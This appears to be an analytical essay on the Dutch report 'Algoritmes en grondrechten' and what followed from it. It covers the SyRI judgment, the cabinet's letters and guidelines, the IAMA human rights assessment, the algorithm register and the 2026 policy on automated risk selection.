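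The court rejected several of the claimants' arguments. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to create a pressing social need for such measures. It did not agree that SyRI collected data at random, and it assumed that the system was not using deep learning at the time, although the legislation left room for it. It also recognised safeguards, such as a closed list of participating bodies and limits on how long they could keep data. But it held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, as Article 8 of the ECHR requires, and was therefore not binding.

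Much of The Hague District Court's reasoning concerned transparency. The state explained that the risk model gave points for certain indicators, more for less probable ones, and that a score above a set threshold produced a potential hit. It would not disclose the indicators, because people might adapt their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check the state's claim that this was a simple decision tree. It found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and stressed that outsiders had to be able to check the system because it might discriminate, even unintentionally. Gerards and colleagues had called almost exactly these problems the most urgent.

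Privacy was also a concern in its own right. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property records. The state could keep a risk report for up to two years without telling the person concerned, and the court held that such a report significantly affected private life even if no investigation followed. A fair trial would not have helped people whom SyRI had not flagged, because they had no decision to contest, but the court held that they too should reasonably be able to track what happened to their data.

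If the state had published the whole model, the transparency objection would have been much weaker, but the amount of data would have stayed the same. In a case note, Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020) list three principles that the legislation failed to meet: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose they were collected for) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). The Hague District Court mentions only the lack of transparency and verifiability in its summary. It weighed the circumstances together, so the judgment leaves open whether the volume of data alone would have been enough to strike down the law.

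The judgment only partly supports the view that surveillance was an old problem. The judges said they could not simply apply the Strasbourg rulings on mass interception, because SyRI worked differently. But they relied on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about stored fingerprints and DNA, for the idea that a state introducing new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

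Privacy was also easier to rely on in court. The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so it had to justify the interference, and its secrecy about the system weakened its case. To prove indirect discrimination, the claimants would probably have needed figures that only the state had. The report's ranking therefore described the problems with SyRI quite well but was a poor guide to which legal claim would succeed against it.

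The researchers had also set aside data protection law, which shaped the court's ruling. The court interpreted Article 8 using the principles of the GDPR and the EU Charter, and found that the legislation did not meet those principles.

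## What the report asked of the state and what Dutch policy took from it

The final chapter of *Algoritmes en grondrechten* describes what the legislator, the administration and the courts each have to do, but the report has no list of recommendations. Gerards and colleagues think the state has the leading role even when a private company causes the problem. They set no deadlines, draft no legislation and don't name an agency to take charge. That is reasonable for a quick scan, but it makes it hard to check years later whether the government did what they asked.

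### A task for each branch of the state

The legislator has to provide a legal basis whenever the government's use of algorithms restricts rights, and to keep reviewing existing laws as the technology changes. The report's examples include police data mining and the use of connected devices in criminal investigations. A detective could learn from smart thermostat data, for instance, when someone is at home without entering the house, and a law written for house searches may not cover that.

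"Algoritmes en grondrechten" also recommends a legal basis for government pressure on platforms to remove posts. Because the Dutch constitution bans prior restraint, such a statute could cover posts that are already online but not checks before publication.

The administration has to be open about how it makes decisions, so that people can discover and contest infringements of their rights. It must also involve people sufficiently in decisions that seriously affect those rights, and make sure that someone supervises both companies and public bodies and enforces the rules.

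Positive obligations may also require the state to regulate private parties, such as employers who monitor staff with sensors. Other disputes between private parties will go to the civil courts. The researchers expected judges to develop the case law on horizontal effect as companies used more algorithms.

Courts have a central role because most violations affect individuals, who will bring concrete cases. But a judge can only assess what the parties can show. If the administration does not explain its algorithms, the courts can't fully make up for the missing explanation except by ordering disclosure, as the Council of State did with the nitrogen program AERIUS.

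Gerards and colleagues end by asking how to make algorithms more neutral and transparent, and how to keep equal treatment and procedural rights effective in the meantime. They call for combining technical and legal solutions but do not specify the technical ones.

### The minister's response

Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren sent her promised substantive response in a letter on 28 March 2019 (Ministerie van BZK, 2019). She wrote that the researchers had convincingly shown that smart algorithms raise new and far-reaching rights problems, and she agreed with them that the main ones were bias and lack of transparency.

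Her promises were mostly about research and guidance:

- The minister for legal protection was exploring extra statutory safeguards for the government's use of Big Data.
- A working group of several ministries was drafting guidelines to help supervisors and courts understand government algorithms.
- The cabinet would study how equal treatment law and data protection law fit together when an organisation uses an algorithm.
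- A new manual for civil servants who check plans against higher law would cover algorithms explicitly.

Ollongren also suggested that laws on fast-changing technology could have an end date or start as temporary experiments. She did not take up the report's example of police data mining.

She postponed the question of whether the Constitution needed amending. The quick scan had not tried to answer it, and she thought follow-up research would be necessary eventually but not soon, because the technologies were still developing. This is a weak reason for waiting, since they will probably still be developing in ten years.

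### Does the GDPR answer the report?

For solutions, Ollongren relied heavily on the GDPR, which the researchers had left out. She pointed to its ban in principle on processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, its mandatory impact assessment for risky processing, and people's right to see their own data. She also mentioned a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble about mathematical measures against discrimination.

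It was fair to cite the GDPR, because its impact assessment covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. An organisation that does the assessment properly should notice a risk of discrimination.

The GDPR does little to solve the problem of proof, because it doesn't give claimants group figures, and its ban on processing sensitive data can make such figures harder to produce. A recital in the GDPR creates no separate duty. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it was of little use to opponents of a farm permit who wanted to check a nitrogen calculation. For cases like theirs, Ollongren had to rely on the Council of State's AERIUS ruling, which she also cited.

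Within seven months the cabinet had conceded much of this. In a letter of 8 October 2019, Minister Sander Dekker wrote that existing rules, including the GDPR, were not tailored enough to analyses that use algorithms (Minister voor Rechtsbescherming, 2019). He proposed considering an exception to the ban on using sensitive data, so that developers could use such data to detect and correct discrimination.

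### The letters and guidelines of October 2019

Dekker's letter was one of three that the cabinet sent to parliament that day, along with an action plan for AI and a policy letter on AI, public values and human rights from Ministerie van BZK (2019). The policy letter has the clearest link to the Utrecht study. Ollongren wrote that it built on her March response, and its annex lists the study first among its sources on opportunities and risks. Her table of risks covers discrimination, privacy, free expression, dignity, autonomy and fair trial, but not the right to vote or to demonstrate.

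Ollongren promised a platform on which public bodies could share knowledge, and design principles for developers, starting with non-discrimination. Her ministry had also published a special issue of the comic *Donald Duck* about AI and fundamental rights. But she thought it was too early to judge whether controls such as standards and audits worked, or to make them mandatory.

Dekker's letter came with guidelines for government algorithms, *Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmes door overheden*. They cover topics such as explaining results in plain language, validating a model (checking that it does what its designers intended) and periodically auditing its accuracy. They also cover whether a supervisor or judge can test an analysis afterwards. Dekker explained that an agency has to set up its method and data so that others can reproduce the result. Gerards and colleagues had warned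 that judges might not be able to reproduce a result when the dataset keeps changing.

The guidelines were not binding. Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, wanted to test them first and then put the parts that worked into law. He already had some ideas for such a law. Public bodies would have to tell the public about their profiling, even when it did not lead to a fully automated decision. They would not be allowed to use algorithms too complex for anyone to reasonably explain. In fully automated decisions based on profiling, they might also be barred from using an algorithm that changed its own rules without human control. France's Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in 2018.

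A large exception let agencies withhold information that people might use to game the system. The interests that could justify this included taxation, social security and the detection of offences, the fields in which secret risk models had caused most concern. The state defended its secrecy about the fraud-detection system SyRI on much the same grounds, and lost in court four months later.

Dekker limited his plans to the government because many companies work across borders and he thought EU rules would suit them better. This left the EU to do much of the regulation of private parties that the report had asked for.

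The cabinet did not know exactly which systems the guidelines should cover. Members of parliament asked for a list of all intrusive analyses by central government, such as SyRI. The responsible ministers replied on 20 May 2020, in written answers published by the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2020), that no such list existed. The justice ministry also commissioned a study of the guidelines' effects on local government, reported in VNG Realisatie's *Impactanalyse Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmen door gemeenten* (2020).

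### The IAMA

The best-known product of this policy is the IAMA, an assessment of how an algorithm would affect human rights. Four members of the cabinet announced it in a letter of 10 June 2021, as part of the follow-up to the October 2019 policy letter (Ministerie van BZK, 2021). The cabinet had commissioned it from Utrecht University, and Gerards wrote it with her colleagues Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis.

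A public body brings together people such as managers, lawyers and data scientists to discuss a series of questions and record their answers. They first discuss why the body wants an algorithm and what legal basis it has for using one. Then they look at the data and the algorithm, including possible bias, and at how staff will use the results, who can overrule those results and how the body will inform the public.

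The last part is about fundamental rights and has seven steps. The invented municipality from earlier, whose risk model flags 30% of one ethnic group and 10% of everyone else, could work through them like this:

1. Identify the rights at stake, here equal treatment and private life.
2. Check whether specific laws apply, such as the General Equal Treatment Act.
3. Decide how serious the infringement is.
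4. State the aim, in this case finding incorrect benefit payments.
5. Ask whether the model is suitable, for example whether it finds more errors than random checks would.
6. Ask whether it is necessary, or whether a simpler model with fewer data would do.
7. Weigh the benefits against the harm to those rights.

If the municipality can't justify the harm at the end, it should change the model or drop it.

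These steps closely follow the legal test in the 2018 report. The four groups in the IAMA's overview of rights also largely match the report's. The main change is that officials are meant to apply the test before they use the algorithm, whereas a court applies it after someone has complained.

The IAMA's weakness is that the organisation assesses itself. In the 2021 letter, the cabinet presented it as a voluntary aid, so a municipality could skip it. Utrecht researchers later guided public bodies through 15 assessments and published the lessons in 2024 as *IAMA in actie*. Because these assessments were guided, they can help improve the questions but can't show how thoroughly officials would answer them on their own.

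### Pressure for binding rules

The childcare benefits scandal had changed the politics of the subject by 2021. After a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, the House asked for a legal framework for AI and for work on an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use. The Ministry of the Interior (BZK) and its partners responded with a policy agenda in a June 2021 letter. They promised a legal basis for using sensitive data to prevent discrimination, a proposal for further statutory safeguards, and a trial of a register, for which they would look at the existing registers in Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam.

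The same letter contains a table of standards and instruments that shows whether each is binding. Only the GDPR's impact assessment is marked as mandatory. The cabinet described almost all of its own instruments as non-binding.

Amnesty International called for binding human rights assessments in its 2021 report on the scandal. In April 2022, the House adopted a motion by Kauthar Bouchallikh and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz that asked the government to require such an assessment before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The following month, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only three of nine government algorithms it had examined met all its basic requirements.

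The government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Earlier that year, it had announced plans to make registration a legal duty, at least for high-risk algorithms. The register meets part of the report's call for transparency, because people need to know a system exists before they can ask about it. But people can't learn from the register whether an algorithm selected them, and public bodies write their own entries.

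In *Data-ethiek* (2023), a message to parliament, the Rathenau Instituut acknowledged that the cabinet had already started a great deal but thought it could do more. It also warned that the risks of algorithms can rarely be eliminated, and that politicians would have to make hard choices about non-discrimination, privacy and security. This is a useful correction to the cabinet's approach, because politicians still have to make these choices even when a questionnaire identifies them.

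In a motion from the 2024–2025 session of the Tweede Kamer, some members of parliament said that authorities were still using opaque risk indicators to select people for fraud checks. They wanted the government to actively tell citizens that they could object.

### Where things stood in 2026

The cabinet's most detailed recent account concerns automated risk selection, in which software picks out the files that an official should examine. In October 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised that this does not count as a fully automated decision, and needs no specific law, if an agency meets five conditions:

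- It investigates and prevents discrimination before it uses the tool.
- It tests for discrimination at regular intervals afterwards.
- Legal consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
- The person can find out about the selection if a decision follows.

A network of public service providers then commissioned a study of how its members used automated risk selection. The state secretary for the interior, Eric van der Burg, responded on 12 June 2026 in Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The organisations had taken first steps to test for bias, but did not yet do so systematically. Those interviewed did not mention in their decisions that software had selected the file, although some were working on doing so. The study was limited, so its findings may not hold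 for the whole government. They concern the same two problems that Gerards and colleagues had called urgent eight years earlier.

Van der Burg was more positive about human intervention, which he considered meaningful because an employee always examined the file before anyone made a decision. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In its annex, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van BZK agreed with the researchers that more research was needed on how a risk selection influences the employee. The 2018 report had raised similar doubts about human review.

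Progress on legislation was slow. The use of sensitive data for bias testing, which Dekker had raised in 2019 and the cabinet had promised to arrange in 2021, was still under study. Whether risk selection should have its own legal basis was also under study. Van der Burg promised parliament news in October 2026 about a possible change to the General Administrative Law Act.

Technical work had progressed further. In 2025 the government's economic research bureau (CPB) developed a selectivity scan with Statistics Netherlands and the employee insurance agency UWV. The scan links the agency's selections to data such as migration background without letting the agency see those data. It can also reveal unequal treatment when employees make the selections themselves. The developers tested it on one UWV tool, and the ministry was examining how to make it available across government. The scan comes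 close to the combination of technical and legal solutions that the researchers had asked for, because it produces the group figures needed to test for indirect discrimination while protecting people's data.

The ministry also updated the IAMA in February 2026 and planned an online version. It intended to promote the assessment among public bodies and stress the importance of repeating and publishing it. It was still filling the algorithm register. The June response mentions no statutory duty to use the IAMA or the register. The GDPR's impact assessment, by contrast, is mandatory when an agency processes personal data for automated risk selection.

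Article 27 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the duty parliament requested in 2022. It requires public bodies, and some private organisations, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will supervise the system and what the organisation will do if things go wrong. The new IAMA already includes these requirements, although in June 2026 the ministry was still waiting for the EU's official template.

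The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 27 was to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. In June 2026 the ministry still described the duty as upcoming. The current text of the regulation will show whether the date has changed.

Article 27 also won't cover algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. A simple points system may not count as AI, yet it can be just as secret and discriminatory as a self-learning model. The ministry was helping to develop a separate Dutch standard for testing such profiling algorithms for bias.

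### How much came from the report

Judging by the documents, the report's influence on policy was direct but fairly narrow. Ollongren answered the report in March 2019, based her October policy letter on that answer, and in 2021 presented the IAMA as a result of that letter. Dekker also cited the report, but mainly as background, for example on the lack of an agreed definition of Big Data.

The resemblance between the report and the IAMA is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because Gerards worked on both and the same ministry paid for both. She would probably have used the same legal test even if nobody in government had read the report. The ministry's decision to ask Utrecht for an assessment is better evidence that it valued the report, though the letters don't give its reasons for choosing the university.

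Other parts of the policy had different origins. The Minister for Legal Protection traced the guidelines to a cabinet letter of November 2016, more than a year before the Utrecht study existed. The letter responded to a report on Big Data by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy. He also mentioned motions from parliament. In one, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) complained that algorithms were in use throughout government without anyone having an overview of them or control over them, and referred to warnings from the Council of State. The register followed from a motion after the childcare benefits inquiry.

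The report's clearest contribution was to widen the debate beyond privacy to equal treatment and fair procedure, which Ollongren called an important addition. There is much less evidence that it brought binding rules closer. Parliament pressed for those after the scandal, and the first general duty to assess an algorithm's effects on fundamental rights will come from the EU.
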